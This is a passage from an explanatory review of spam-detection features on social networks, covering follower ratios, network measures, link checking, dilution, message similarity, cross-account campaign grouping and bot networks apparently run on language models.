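Some spammers on X now have a direct reason to collect followers. In July 2023 the company began sharing advertising revenue with people who post, and the payments rise with views. Some accounts responded by posting meaningless replies under popular posts, where many people would see them. In *Impression Zombies*, Uehara and Murayama (2026) collected replies to 101 popular Japanese posts in July 2024 and labelled 993 of the accounts that posted them as reply spammers and 4,504 as general users.

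| Following-to-follower ratio | Reply spammers | General users |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 or more | 7% | 35% |
| Within 0.10 of 1 | 32% | 15% |

General users had higher ratios than reply spammers, averaging 2.93 against 1.26. A rule that flagged every account with a ratio of 2 or more would catch about 70 of the reply spammers and wrongly flag about 1,580 general users. Only 4% of the flagged accounts would be spam accounts, compared with 18% of the whole collection, so picking accounts at random would find a higher proportion of spam.

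"Follow back" was the two-word phrase that most strongly distinguished the reply spammers' profiles from those of general users, and some of these spammers had tens of thousands of followers. Uehara and Murayama infer that the accounts trade follows, perhaps to qualify for payments, and add that some may have bought followers.

The labels did not depend on the ratio, so the comparison avoids the circularity in some early studies. They did depend partly on whether an account's name and profile were in a language other than Japanese, so some of the difference may come from following habits that vary by language rather than from spam. Either way, a classifier trained on 2010 data to treat a high ratio as a sign of spam would make the wrong inference here. Retraining could reverse that association, but a ratio near 1 would still be weak evidence, because 15% of general users have one too.

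### Features that depend on other people's links

Chao Yang and colleagues responded to bought followers with features that a spammer cannot change alone. The simplest is the share of followed accounts that follow back:

follow-back share = accounts that follow each other / accounts followed

Suppose ten of the 200 accounts that the example spam account follows also follow it. Its follow-back share is 10/200, or 0.05. Buying 180 followers does not change this share, because the spam account does not follow them.

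| | News reader | Spam account | Same account with 180 bought followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts followed | 3,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Followers | 300 | 20 | 200 |
| *R* | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| *R′* | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Reputation | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| Follow-back share | 0.1 at most | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The follow-back share, the fraction of followed accounts that follow back, can also make an ordinary news reader look like a spammer. A reader who follows 3,000 accounts and has 300 followers can have at most 300 mutual links, so their share cannot exceed 0.1. Any account that follows at least five times as many accounts as follow it (*R* ≥ 5) has a share of 0.2 or less. This helps explain why spam and legitimate accounts overlap so much on this feature. In Chao Yang and colleagues' data, about 70% of spam accounts had a share below 0.2, but so did about 50% of all accounts. If 1% of accounts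 were spam, a rule that flagged everything below 0.2 would have a precision of about 1.4%, so the feature is of little use on its own.

Cresci and colleagues reported a much higher information gain for the same feature, 0.905, the best of any they tested. They were trying to detect accounts that sellers supply to follow paying customers. The customers have no reason to follow these accounts back, and the result does not carry over to accounts that send spam.

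Another weakness of both the follow-back share and the ratio is that they use an account's current lists. Cresci and colleagues mention accounts that follow someone and then unfollow them within a day. If a spam account unfollows everyone who did not follow it back, its follow-back share rises to 1. Twitter did not disclose when one account had followed another, so an outside researcher could detect this only by checking the lists repeatedly.

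The clustering coefficient, which worked well on Renren, looks at the links among an account's neighbours. For an account with *k* neighbours that have *e* links among them,

*C* = 2*e* / (*k*(*k* − 1))

The clustering coefficient, *C*, is the share of possible pairs among an account's neighbours that are linked. Chao Yang and colleagues used an account's followers as its neighbours, so buying followers who have no links to one another lowers *C* and makes the account look more suspicious. If 19 of the 190 possible pairs among a spammer's 20 followers are linked, *C* is 0.1. Adding 180 unconnected followers raises the number of possible pairs to 19,900 and reduces *C* to about 0.001.

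Betweenness centrality measures how often an account lies on the shortest route between two others. In a network of *n* accounts, with *P*(*s*, *t*) the number of shortest paths from account *s* to account *t*, and *P*(*s*, *t*, *v*) the number of those that pass through *v*,

*B*(*v*) = Σ (*P*(*s*, *t*, *v*) / *P*(*s*, *t*)) / ((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2))

where the sum covers every pair of other accounts. Ordinary people mostly follow others in their own circle. A spam account follows people from unrelated circles and becomes a bridge between them, so Chao Yang and colleagues expected it to score high. There is a catch in the definition, though. Follow links have a direction, so a path can pass through an account only if someone follows it. A spam account with no followers scores exactly zero, however many people it follows.

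The last feature compares the number of accounts followed with how popular those accounts are:

*M* = accounts followed / median follower count of the accounts followed

If the example spammer follows 200 people at random and their median follower count is 100, *M* is 2. A news reader who follows 3,000 accounts with a median of 100,000 followers has an *M* of 0.03, so this feature doesn't mistake the news reader for a spammer. The median is harder to shift than the mean. If the spammer also followed one celebrity with ten million followers, the mean follower count would jump to about 50,000, while the median would barely change. To raise the median substantially, the spammer would need around half of the accounts it follows to be popular, which Chao Yang and colleagues argue would be costly and would reduce the spammer's profit.

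Follower farming weakens that argument. The 100,000 users in Ghosh and colleagues' study were popular and unusually willing to follow back. A spam account that followed 200 of them would probably have an *M* below 0.2 and a higher follow-back share. Its clustering coefficient would rise too, because these users followed one another. About 1.8% of the possible links among them existed, compared with fewer than one in a million across Twitter. Farming followers from this group could therefore improve all these features except perhaps betweenness, whereas buying followers improves only the ratio.

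Some spam accounts also follow one another. Ghosh, Korlam and Ganguly, in *Spammers' Networks within Online Social Networks*, found a giant "spam-farm" of this kind on Twitter. Several detection methods look for such tightly linked groups, but they would have missed most of the fake accounts on Renren, where about 80% had no link to another fake account. Most of the other accounts' links to fake accounts seem to have been accidental, made when software that looked for popular users picked another fake account.

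Ghosh, Viswanath and colleagues tried penalising the people who follow spammers. Their method, Collusionrank, gives known spammers a negative score and passes part of it to their followers, then to their followers' followers, and so on. Starting from 600 known spammers, it put 94% of all 41,352 spammers into the bottom tenth of users, because the same people tend to follow many spammers. It also lowered the rank of legitimate users who follow back indiscriminately. The researchers intended this as a deterrent, but it means that a low score alone doesn't prove an account is spam.

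### How much the network features add

Chao Yang and colleagues ranked the 18 features in their classifier by three measures, and the rankings depended heavily on the measure. The following-to-follower ratio tied for first by information gain but came 15th by AUC. Betweenness came third by information gain and last by the chi-squared statistic. *M*, the feature built to resist evasion, ranked 16th or 17th on all three, so a feature can be hard to evade and still provide little information about most accounts.

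Adding all ten new features to eight existing ones raised a random forest's detection rate from 73.7% to 84.8% and cut its false positive rate from 1.3% to 0.4%. Four of the ten measured automated posting or the speed of following, so the network features may account for only part of the improvement.

They also take a lot of data to compute. *R* requires only two numbers from a profile, but the follow-back share requires the full lists of followers and accounts followed, and the clustering coefficient also requires a list for every neighbour. When Wang collected his data in 2010, Twitter allowed 150 requests an hour and the median account had around 300 followers, so fetching one list per follower would have taken about two hours for the median account. Betweenness depends on paths through the whole network, so Chao Yang and colleagues could only estimate it from samples.

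A platform already holds its users' friend and follower lists and has no request limit, although computing exact betweenness on a network of hundreds of millions of accounts takes a very large amount of computation. Cresci and colleagues found that the most informative features were also the hardest to collect. A classifier they built from the easier ones still classified more than 95% of their original accounts correctly.

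## Links in messages

Counting links is far cheaper than mapping an account's network, because it needs only the account's own messages. The basic feature is the URL ratio:

URL ratio = messages that contain a link / all messages

Researchers also use links per message, which counts every link, so a message with two links adds two to the total. Links per word gives a bare link a higher score than a link at the end of a long comment. The share of distinct links is the number of different links divided by the total posted, and it falls when an account keeps posting the same link.

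On Facebook, Stringhini and colleagues counted only links to other websites. Most Facebook messages with a link pointed to another Facebook page, since shared videos and group invitations contain such links. Counting them would have given ordinary users a high ratio of messages with links.

### Why links gave spammers away

Spammers on Twitter in 2010 generally made money by getting people to visit outside websites, but few people did. *@spam* measured a clickthrough rate of 0.13%, or about one visit for every 770 times a spam link reached somebody. Thomas (2013), in *The Role of the Underground Economy in Social Network Spam and Abuse*, reported that only 2.3% of the spam links got any clicks. At those rates, a spammer had good reason to put a link in nearly every message.

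Benevenuto and colleagues ranked the share of tweets with links first among their features. Chao Yang and colleagues ranked the URL ratio second of 18 features by AUC, behind a version that counts distinct links. Both studies used links to define spam, which inflates the feature's ranking. The honeypot data is fairer evidence, because spam accounts entered it by contacting strangers. Stringhini and colleagues called 416 of these spam accounts "greedy", meaning that every message contained spam, and 98 "stealthy", meaning that they slipped occasional spam into ordinary-looking messages.

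Legitimate accounts also post many links. Chao Yang and colleagues collected 14.4 million tweets containing 5.8 million links, about 0.4 per tweet, and nearly all of those tweets came from accounts they did not label as spam. News outlets, shops and hobbyists may link in almost every post. The accounts in this table are made up and have 50 messages each. The spam account posted 60 links to three pages and used 600 words in total.

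| Account | URL ratio | Links per message | Links per word | Share of distinct links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam account | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| News outlet | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Shop | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Hobbyist | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.75 |

A news outlet can include links in at least as large a share of its messages as a spam account does, so any URL ratio threshold that catches the spam account also catches the outlet. The share of links that are distinct can separate the two, because the spam account repeats its links more often. But a shop that keeps advertising the same eight products also repeats its links, so it looks similar to the spam account on this measure. A spammer who used a new link each time would look like the news outlet.

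Shops also make accounts hard to label. Chao Yang and colleagues ran their full classifier on 3,500 unlabelled accounts, and it flagged 70. They read these and found 37 that posted spam, 25 suspicious advertisers and eight mistakes. Their reported precision of 88.6% counts the advertisers as spam, although their own definition excluded advertisers whose links were harmless. If all 25 had harmless links, precision was 53%.

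### Checking where links lead

The URL ratio is the same whether a message links to a newspaper or a phishing page. To tell them apart, a platform has to check where the link leads. The method that uses the fewest resources is to look up the address in a blacklist of known malicious sites. A more careful check follows any redirects to the final address, and the most thorough one loads the landing page and examines its content.

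Blacklists were too slow for Twitter. *@spam* found that more than 90% of visitors saw a spam page before any blacklist listed it. Blacklists were also inaccurate in earlier studies that Thomas cites, missing 40% to 98% of spam and wrongly listing 0.5% to 27% of legitimate items. Blocking whole domains would block many legitimate links too, because 53% of the domains that Thomas found in spam tweets appeared more often in legitimate tweets.

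Link shorteners help spammers evade blacklists. A shortener turns a long address into a short one on its own domain and forwards visitors to the original page. Shorteners became popular on Twitter because Twitter limited tweets to 140 characters. If a filter checks only the visible address against a blacklist, it finds the shortener's domain, and blocking that domain would also block everyone else's short links. Spammers can also create a new short link as soon as the old one is blacklisted.

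Wang, Navathe and colleagues, in *Click Traffic Analysis of Short URL Spam on Twitter* (2013), studied 641,423 short links from Bitly, the most common shortener in their data, and labelled 18,496 of them as spam. One spam link drew more than 2.5 million clicks. The account that created a link was a poor indicator of spam, because three legitimate services that automatically shortened links for many users had created over 31% of the spam links. Of the ten most active accounts that created only spam links, several had names that sounded like news outlets. The researchers classified links as spam or legitimate with 90.8% accuracy, using the number of clicks and the countries and websites they came from. Because this method relies on click data, it cannot protect a link's first visitors.

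*Design and Evaluation of a Real-Time URL Spam Filtering Service* (Grier, Ma and colleagues, 2011) describes Monarch, a system meant to classify links as soon as someone posted them. Monarch opened each link in a real web browser and recorded the redirects, the text of the page, any pop-up windows and every address that the page contacted. It also looked up where the servers were. A logistic regression, which adds up a learned weight for each feature, then labelled the link as spam or not. Monarch ignored who had posted the link, so a spam link could not escape detection because it came from a compromised account with a good history.

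Thomas reports that Monarch missed 17.6% of spam links and wrongly flagged 0.87% of legitimate ones. It took 5.54 seconds per link, nearly all of it spent waiting for pages to load. A platform could either delay a post for those few seconds or publish it and block the link afterwards if it was spam. Grier and colleagues estimated that Monarch could check 15 million links a day, about as many as Twitter received, for a little under $800.

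If 8% of those 15 million links led to spam, the same share as in *@spam*, Monarch would catch about 989,000 spam links a day and miss about 211,000. It would also wrongly flag about 120,000 legitimate links, for a precision of about 89%. This may overstate the number of mistakes, because Thomas took the labels for Twitter links from blacklists, and some of the "legitimate" links were probably spam that no blacklist had caught.

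Monarch missed 31% of spam when it used only the posted address, and 19% when it loaded the page and used every address the browser contacted. Adding information about the tweet and its author made no measurable difference, although the labels were based on web addresses, which may favour features of web addresses. Monarch also needed training on spam from the network it was protecting. When Thomas trained it on links from spam email, it missed 99% of the spam on Twitter.

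Twitter checked links itself. *PhishAri* (2013), a phishing detector, tested these checks on 309,321 tweets with links. Twitter initially passed 492 tweets but had marked their links as suspicious when the researchers checked again three days later. PhishAri had caught 84.6% of these at the start. The comparison covers only phishing that Twitter eventually noticed. *SpiderDuck*, a post on Twitter's blog, describes a service that fetched every link in a tweet and made the page's details available to Twitter's other services within seconds.

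Fetching linked pages quickly did not solve the problem. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* (2022) tracked phishing links on Twitter and Facebook and compared pages hosted on free website builders with pages on the phishers' own domains.

| Share of phishing links removed | Own domain | Free hosting |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, after 3 hours | 32% | 10% |
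| Twitter, after 16 hours | over 70% | 21% |
| Facebook, after 3 hours | 47% | 6% |
| Facebook, after 16 hours | over 50% | 10% |

Free hosting probably helps phishers for the same reason shorteners do. The domain also serves many legitimate sites, so the platform has to judge each page separately. Judging pages separately was one of Monarch's design goals. *From Past to Present* (2025), a survey of malicious link detection, still lists instant verdicts, scalability and adaptation to changing spam among the goals for such systems.

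Security tools also differ in which links they flag as malicious. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of mobile messaging scams that people had posted on Reddit, submitted the links to VirusTotal, which checks each link with dozens of security scanners. The scanners' verdicts differed substantially, so the number of links counted as malicious depends on how many scanners must flag a link.

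### Dilution

A spammer can lower the URL ratio without giving up any links by posting harmless messages in between, which is called dilution. Suppose a classifier flags every account with a URL ratio above 0.25. An account that has posted 50 messages, all with links, has a ratio of 1. If it adds 150 harmless messages, its ratio is 50/200, or 0.25, and the classifier no longer flags it. In general, an account with *m* link messages gets down to a threshold *T* once it has posted

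harmless messages = *m*(1/*T* − 1)

Spammers can lower the share of their messages that contain links by also posting harmless messages. To bring that share down to a threshold of 0.25, an account needs three harmless messages for every link message. At a threshold of 0.1 it needs nine, so an account with 50 link messages would need 450 harmless ones instead of 150. A lower threshold therefore makes evasion more work, but it also flags many more ordinary people, since the tweets Chao Yang and colleagues collected averaged 0.4 links each.

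Dilution with harmless messages also lowers links per message and links per word. It does not change the share of links that are distinct, because messages without links don't count towards it. Link inspection is unaffected too, since a phishing page is just as easy to recognise when the account has also posted 150 harmless messages. If the classifier counts only the latest 40 messages, old harmless posts cannot offset a new burst of links.

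Chao Yang and colleagues found that some spam accounts missed by earlier classifiers mixed filler tweets with their links, which lowers the URL ratio. One account posted famous quotations between its links to phishing and scam sites. Other accounts might use tweets copied from other people, or meaningless words. The researchers rated the URL ratio as low in robustness because software can easily post such filler. They did not report how many of the missed accounts used it.

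Stringhini and colleagues' data show how diluted spam fared in practice. They grouped spam accounts into campaigns by resolving shortened links and looking for accounts that advertised the same page. These are the eight largest campaigns by number of messages, in order of how often each account posted:

| Messages per account per day | Average account lifetime | Average followers or friends gained | Networks | What it advertised |
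|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (stealthy) | 198 days | 112 | Twitter | Making money |
| 0.08 | 135 days | 94 | Twitter | Ad network |
| 0.15 (stealthy) | 120 days | 87 | Twitter | Making money |
| 0.32 | 52 days | 36 | Twitter, Facebook | Adult dating |
| 0.40 | 33 days | 43 | Twitter | Ad network |
| 0.79 | 25 days | 52 | Twitter | Adult dating |
| 1.67 | 10 days | 23 | Twitter, Facebook | Adult dating |
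| 1.88 | 8 days | 18 | Twitter, Facebook | Adult site |

Across the eight campaigns, accounts always lasted longer when the campaign posted more slowly. In the two stealthy campaigns, only 20% to 40% of the messages contained spam, and the accounts lasted 120 and 198 days. But these are correlations, and other things varied along with the posting rate. The two fastest campaigns advertised adult sites and ran on Facebook, which deleted spam accounts much sooner than Twitter did. Accounts in the campaign with a posting rate of 0.08 lasted longer than those in one of the stealthy campaigns, so slow posting may explain more than mixing spam with other messages does. Twitter deleted most of the earliest spam accounts only after the researchers reported them, so some lifetimes may partly reflect how long the researchers took to find an account.

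The posting rates are questionable. The campaign with a rate of 0.79 had 485 accounts and 1,020 messages, about two per account, while the campaign with a rate of 0.08 had 282 accounts and 9,343 messages, about 33 per account. Dividing the messages per account by the average account lifetimes gives 0.08 and 0.25 messages a day, which reverses the campaigns' order. The researchers may have seen only some of the messages, but the comparison between these two campaigns is still less reliable than the reported rates suggest.

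Most spammers did not try to make their accounts last. Thomas studied 1.1 million suspended Twitter accounts and found that 77% lost access within a day of their first tweet. Some spammers posted in short bursts, while others kept accounts for a long time and posted a little each day.

### Spam with no link to count

All eight spam accounts that contacted the MySpace honeypots displayed their spam on their profiles and sent no messages, so their URL ratio is undefined. Stringhini and colleagues left accounts like these out of their classifier, which analyzed only feeds. A text search of messages also misses web addresses and phone numbers in images unless the platform first runs text recognition on the images.

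Many scams now start with a conversation. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes a honeypot that used a language model to pose as potential victims and chat with scammers who approached them. Because scammers often switch channels, the system could continue conversations that moved to WhatsApp. One scammer opened on Truth Social with a compliment about the victim's posts, and after five days and about a dozen messages asked for a WhatsApp or Telegram contact. The conversation there later included a link to a genuine Bitcoin magazine, which a link checker would probably not have blocked. On day 12, the scammer asked the victim to install a fake trading app.

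The links in job scams can be genuine as well. *Anansi* (2026) describes scams in which victims do small paid tasks and then lose money when the scammer makes them pay in advance for more tasks. About 18% of the tasks involved YouTube, and 14% involved real pages in app stores, where victims took screenshots to prove they had done the work. The scammers ran both kinds of task mainly through Telegram groups, and the researchers suspected most of the other "employees" in these groups were bots.

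Once a conversation moves to another platform, the original network can't check later messages, and the new platform may do little to stop the scammer. *Conning the Crypto Conman* (2024) found that WhatsApp had blocked 32% of the people who posed as technical support for cryptocurrency users, and Telegram had blocked none. Scammers who offer to recover lost accounts also try to move victims to WhatsApp or Facebook, according to *ScamChatBot* (2024).

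Links are still common in scams. *A First Look at Scams on YouTube* (2021) found that 79% of 668 scam videos sent viewers to an external website, and only 7% told them to call a phone number. *Pirates of Charity* (2024), a study of fake donation appeals on five platforms, found that links made up 114 of the 169 fraudulent contact channels on X (67%), so checking only links would have missed about a third of them. On Facebook, the scammers relied more on email addresses.

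Text messages show a similar mix. In *An Overview of 7726 User Reports*, Agarwal, Suarez-Tangil and Vasek (2025) analysed 1.35 million reports that British mobile users made over four months in 2024. Most of the reported texts contained links, but the most common type of scam was the "wrong number" message, in which the sender pretends to have reached the wrong person to start a conversation. Every reported message had already got past the operator's filters, so the reports are good evidence of what filters miss, but they probably overstate how common "wrong number" scams are among all scam texts.

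Some reply spammers on X earn money from views, so they no longer need to send people to other sites. Uehara and Murayama note that these spammers rarely post external links.

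## Repeated and similar messages

Spammers who leave out links still have to reach many people, and the easiest way is to send them all the same message. Stringhini and colleagues found that most of the spam accounts they observed sent messages that were very similar in length and wording.

The crudest feature is a duplicate count, the number of an account's messages that exactly repeat another one. Spammers can evade it by changing a single word in each message. When Chao Yang and colleagues retested four earlier classifiers, Wang's performed worst, with a detection rate as low as 61%, compared with 78% for the best. They attributed this to its use of duplicate counts, whereas the others measured similarity or looked for spam words.

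A spam-word feature is the share of a message's words that appear on a list of words spammers favour. Chu, Widjaja and Wang built such a list in *Detecting Social Spam Campaigns on Twitter* (2012), with phrases like "buy Viagra online" in mind. Word lists miss new products and deliberate misspellings such as "v14gr4".

Message similarity counts the words that an account's messages share, so it tolerates small changes. Newer systems can compare meanings instead by using sentence embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes from a sentence. After training on large amounts of text, the network gives similar lists to sentences with similar meanings, so the distance between two lists indicates how much the meanings differ.

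### The formula S

Stringhini and colleagues measured similarity with

*S* = Σ *c*(*p*) / (*l*ₐ × *l*ₚ)

where *c*(*p*) is the number of words that the two messages in a pair *p* share, the sum covers every possible pair of an account's messages, *l*ₐ is the average message length and *l*ₚ is the number of pairs.

Suppose an account posts "Win a free phone today", "Win a free laptop today" and "Win a free watch today". The three messages form three pairs, and each pair shares four words, so the sum is 12. The average length is five words, and 5 × 3 is 15, so *S* is 12/15, or 0.8. *S* would be 1 if the messages were identical and 0 if no two shared a word.

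Stringhini and colleagues wrote that an account sending similar messages will have a low *S*, but their printed formula gives it a high one. They also did not specify whether length is measured in words or characters. Counting characters would make every value smaller, but similar messages would still give a higher *S*. The error probably did not harm their classifier, because a random forest learns from labelled examples which side of a threshold spam falls on. However, a fixed rule that flagged accounts with a low *S* would flag those whose messages differ most, including most ordinary users.

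Mixing harmless messages in with spam lowers the similarity score *S* faster than it lowers the URL ratio, because a pair of messages adds to *S* only if both repeat the pitch. If an account posts ten identical spam messages with links and ten unrelated harmless ones of the same length without links, its URL ratio is 0.5, but only 45 of its 190 pairs match, so its *S* is 0.24.

Chao Yang and colleagues found that message similarity tied for second among their 18 features by information gain, but ranked ninth by AUC and 12th by the chi-squared statistic. They chose their spam accounts by malicious links rather than by similar messages, so this ranking avoids the circularity that inflated the URL ratio.

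### Legitimate accounts that repeat themselves

Many harmless accounts score as high on *S* as the spam account in the example. The accounts in this table are made up.

| Account | Messages | *S* |
|---|---|---|
| Spam account | "Win a free phone today", with a different prize each time | 0.80 |
| Weather alerts | "Rain expected in Leeds today", with different weather each time | 0.80 |
| Customer service | "Please send us your order number", each to a different username | 0.86 |
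| Birthday greetings | "Happy birthday Anna", with a different name each time | 0.67 |
| Very short posts | "Good morning", "Good night", "Good grief" | 0.50 |

The customer service account has the highest score, even though it only replies to people who asked for help. The formula counts words and does not account for whether the recipient wanted the message.

In *POISED* (2017), Nilizadeh, Zand and colleagues measured how much repetition on Twitter is harmless. They grouped tweets that shared at least four words in a row and took the 5,000 largest groups, which ranged from 68 tweets to more than 94,000. Fourteen security researchers then labelled the groups, with three judging each one.

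| Type of message | Share of groups | Share of tweets | Average tweets per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 42% | 27% | 163 |
| Posted automatically by apps | 8% | 33% | 1,107 |
| Quotations | 7% | 3% | 102 |
| Other ordinary messages | 44% | 38% | 222 |

Flagging all of these groups as spam would have given a precision of 42% by group and 27% by tweet. Raising the minimum group size would not have helped much, because the apps produced the largest groups on average. Their posts included weather alerts, horoscopes and step counts from fitness trackers. The ordinary messages included birthday wishes, news and jokes that many people had passed on.

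Chao Yang and colleagues' classifier made similar mistakes. Of the eight accounts it wrongly flagged, six kept tweeting about the same topic.

Similarity is harder to judge in short posts because two of them can share half their words by chance. Stringhini and colleagues considered it less useful on Twitter, which limited posts to 140 characters, than on Facebook and MySpace, where they recorded messages of up to 1,100 characters. *Towards Online Spam Filtering in Social Networks* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2012) avoids the problem by not comparing very short messages. Its filter passed any that had no link, because Gao, Chen and colleagues considered them too short to carry out an attack. That was reasonable when most spammers needed a link, but the filter would miss a scammer who opens with "Hi, is this Anna?" and makes the pitch days later.

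### Rewording

Chao Yang and colleagues observed a spam account that urged people to sign up for a service in order to collect their email addresses. It worded the pitch in three ways. The first was "want get more, you need to check" and the second was "you will get more". In the third, the spammer expected to get more and told readers that they could too. No two versions are identical, so the duplicate count is zero, and no two share four words in a row.

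Word overlap works better. The pairs share four, three and three words because the spammer kept reusing "you", "get" and "more". The average length is six words, so *S* is 10/18, or 0.56. But the weather account scores 0.80, so any threshold low enough to catch this spammer would also catch the weather account.

More thorough rewording removes all overlap. "Win a free phone today" and "Claim your new mobile at no cost" make the same offer but share no words, so their similarity score *S* is 0. Chao Yang and colleagues noted that software could already turn one pitch into hundreds of variants, and rated both similarity and duplicate counts low in robustness. Their evidence of rewording was this one account, and they did not measure how many spammers did it.

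Chu and colleagues tried to catch templates that swap in synonyms. They represented each tweet as a vector with one number per word in the vocabulary, giving more weight to words that are rare in the collection, and compared two tweets *A* and *B* by cosine similarity:

cos(*A*, *B*) = Σ *A*ᵢ*B*ᵢ / (√Σ *A*ᵢ² × √Σ *B*ᵢ²)

With plain word counts, two five-word messages that share four words score 4 / (√5 × √5), or 0.8, the same as *S*. To recognise synonyms, Chu and colleagues used a second-order version, which replaces each word with a description of the contexts it appears in. "Free" and "complimentary" then count as similar if they tend to appear beside the same words. Sentence embeddings extend this idea with neural networks trained on far more text.

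The software grouped the tweets that led to one web page by meaning, and the researchers computed a score that was higher when there were fewer groups and the tweets in each were more similar. On its own, this score classified 72.3% of their examples correctly and wrongly flagged 33.7% of the legitimate ones. Guessing "spam" every time would have been right 56% of the time. The result is weak, particularly since the labellers had looked for repeated text and the researchers had tuned the score on the same data. The list of spam words did slightly worse, classifying 70.5% correctly.

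Embeddings make it harder for spammers to hide repetition by rewording their messages, but they also make more legitimate accounts look repetitive. "Rain expected in Leeds today" and "Take an umbrella if you're in Leeds" share few words but have similar meanings. A fan who writes about one football club all day would also get a high similarity score, however varied the writing.

### Comparing messages across accounts

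A spammer can also avoid repetition within an account by sending one message from each of a thousand accounts. An account with one message has no pairs of messages to compare, so *S* is undefined. Detecting the repetition then requires comparing messages across accounts.

Gao and colleagues found spam campaigns on Facebook in 2010 by matching posts that had similar wording or linked to the same destination. To compare texts quickly, they cut each one into overlapping fragments of ten characters, used a hash function to turn every fragment into a number, and kept the 20 smallest numbers as a fingerprint. Two texts matched if at least 19 of those numbers agreed. They then grouped each post with every post it matched, directly or through others. For example, if posts A and B have the same wording but different destinations, and B and C have different wording but the same destination, all three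 end up in one group. To stay out of a group, a spammer has to change both the wording and the destination every time.

Gao and colleagues sorted 2.08 million posts with links into 1.4 million groups. They kept the groups that involved at least five accounts and had a median gap of less than an hour and a half between posts. The 297 groups that met both conditions contained 212,863 posts, and the researchers confirmed 93.9% of these as malicious. They counted about 16% of the posts as confirmed because their links followed the same pattern as links already known to be malicious, so the 93.9% figure isn't fully independent of the method.

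They could not measure how much spam the method missed across the whole collection, but they checked two kinds. The method caught 1,003 of 1,012 links that spammers had disguised, for example by writing "dot" for the full stop. It missed 406 of 8,162 malicious pages on one blogging service, about 5%.

The 2012 filter by Gao, Chen and colleagues applied the same idea to messages as they arrived. It added each new message to a group of similar earlier ones, then used a decision tree to judge the group by six features:

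- the number of messages in the group
- the average time between them
- the average number of links per message
- the number of different links
- the average number of friends, or accounts followed, per sender
- how rarely the senders had written to these recipients before

The first message of a campaign always got through, because it did not yet belong to a group. Gao, Chen and colleagues argued that spammers could not easily change these features without losing reach. For example, a spammer who sends messages more slowly reaches fewer people before the platform reacts.

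On Facebook, the filter caught 80.9% of the spam with a false positive rate of 0.19%. The researchers had labelled only about 0.12% of the wall posts as spam. If the test messages had the same share, precision was about 33%, so two in three blocked messages were not labelled as spam. Some of them probably were spam that the labels had missed, as the researchers acknowledged. On Twitter, the filter caught 69.8% of the spam with a false positive rate of 0.70%. Precision there would be about 74%, despite the worse rates, because the tweets came from trending topics and 2.7% of them were spam.

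Chu and colleagues followed each link in eight million tweets to its final page and treated all the tweets that led to the same page as one campaign, regardless of their wording. They labelled 744 campaigns as spam and 580 as legitimate. Their random forest classifier wrongly classified 4.1% of the legitimate campaigns as spam and missed 6.6% of the spam campaigns.

The best single feature was the number of accounts in a campaign divided by the number of tweets, which classified 85.6% of the campaigns correctly. This ratio averaged 0.86 for legitimate campaigns, in which most people share a page once, and 0.45 for spam. Spammers could raise it by using each account once, but Chu and colleagues pointed out that accounts with followers take effort to build, so spammers reuse them. The regularity of the gaps between tweets was the second-best feature, at 83.0%, though that score may be too high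 because the labellers had seen the timing data.

Nilizadeh and colleagues built POISED, a system that detects spam on Twitter by where messages spread. It first divides users into communities whose members mostly follow one another and identifies the topics each community discusses. For every group of similar messages, it then records the topics of the communities where those messages appeared. A football joke spreads mainly among communities that talk about football, whereas spam from hijacked accounts appears in whichever communities the victims belong to. POISED trains a classifier on these records to separate spam from other messages.

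POISED had a reported precision of 91% and a detection rate of 93%, but these figures counted posts by apps as spam. When weather alerts and step counts were treated as legitimate, the detection rate was 95% and precision fell to 85%. The data also included artificial examples, added so that half of it was spam. The results imply that POISED wrongly flagged about 17% of the legitimate groups, so its precision would be near 70% in the original mix, where about 30% of the groups were spam.

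Nilizadeh and colleagues also simulated a spammer who controlled accounts in 30% of the communities and copied the way a harmless message had spread there, and the detection rate fell to 52%. Rewording is a simpler threat to POISED, because the system must recognise copies of a message by their shared words before it can track how the message spreads.

### Accounts that run on language models

Templates and synonym-swapping software reuse a limited stock of phrases, but a large language model can write a new message every time and can fit a reply to the post it answers. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes an early network of Twitter bots that appeared to use ChatGPT this way.

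Yang and Menczer found the bots because some accounts had posted ChatGPT's refusals without anyone checking them. These refusals may include the phrase "as an AI language model". Yang and Menczer searched for the phrase between October 2022 and April 2023 and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. The phrase was poor evidence of a bot, since 76 of the 100 accounts they checked by hand probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's answers. However, some of the others repeatedly linked to the same three suspicious websites, and 1,140 accounts in the collection had linked to at least one of them. Yang and Menczer named the network "fox8" after one of the sites.

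Most of the accounts looked ordinary when viewed individually. On average they had 74 followers, followed 140 accounts and had posted about 150 tweets, with a balanced mix of original posts, replies and retweets. Many posted selfies stolen from other sites. They mostly promoted cryptocurrency. The detectors of machine-written text available at the time could not reliably tell them from human accounts.

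The fox8 accounts were much easier to recognise as a group. Each followed about 13 others in the network, with little variation, whereas the follower counts of real people vary widely. Any two fox8 accounts were also about 12 times as likely to have replied to each other as two of the other accounts that had posted the phrase.

The three websites, like the shared destinations in the studies by Gao and Chu, let the researchers group accounts by something other than wording. The accounts' mutual following and replies then confirmed the connection. This search would have missed a network that used a new site for each account and filtered out refusals, so fox8 may have been one of the more careless examples. To hide the remaining evidence, its operators would also have had to give up the mutual following and replies, which made the accounts look more popular.

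Chu and colleagues' account reuse and timing features also work on reworded messages, but only once the defender has connected those messages. If the messages don't share a link, a platform could start by looking for accounts that act at the same moments or target the same people. A spammer can avoid this by spreading the activity out, which slows the campaign down.

Later detectors combine several kinds of evidence about one account. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, used three:

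- **Profile:** the name, description, creation date, follower counts and settings. The language model GPT-2 turns the text parts into an embedding.
- **Posting sequence:** a string with one letter for each original post, retweet or reply, in order. The system compresses the string, and a repetitive one shrinks more.
- **Machine-written text:** scores from two tools that estimate how likely a language model is to have written each tweet, summarised by their average, spread and extremes.

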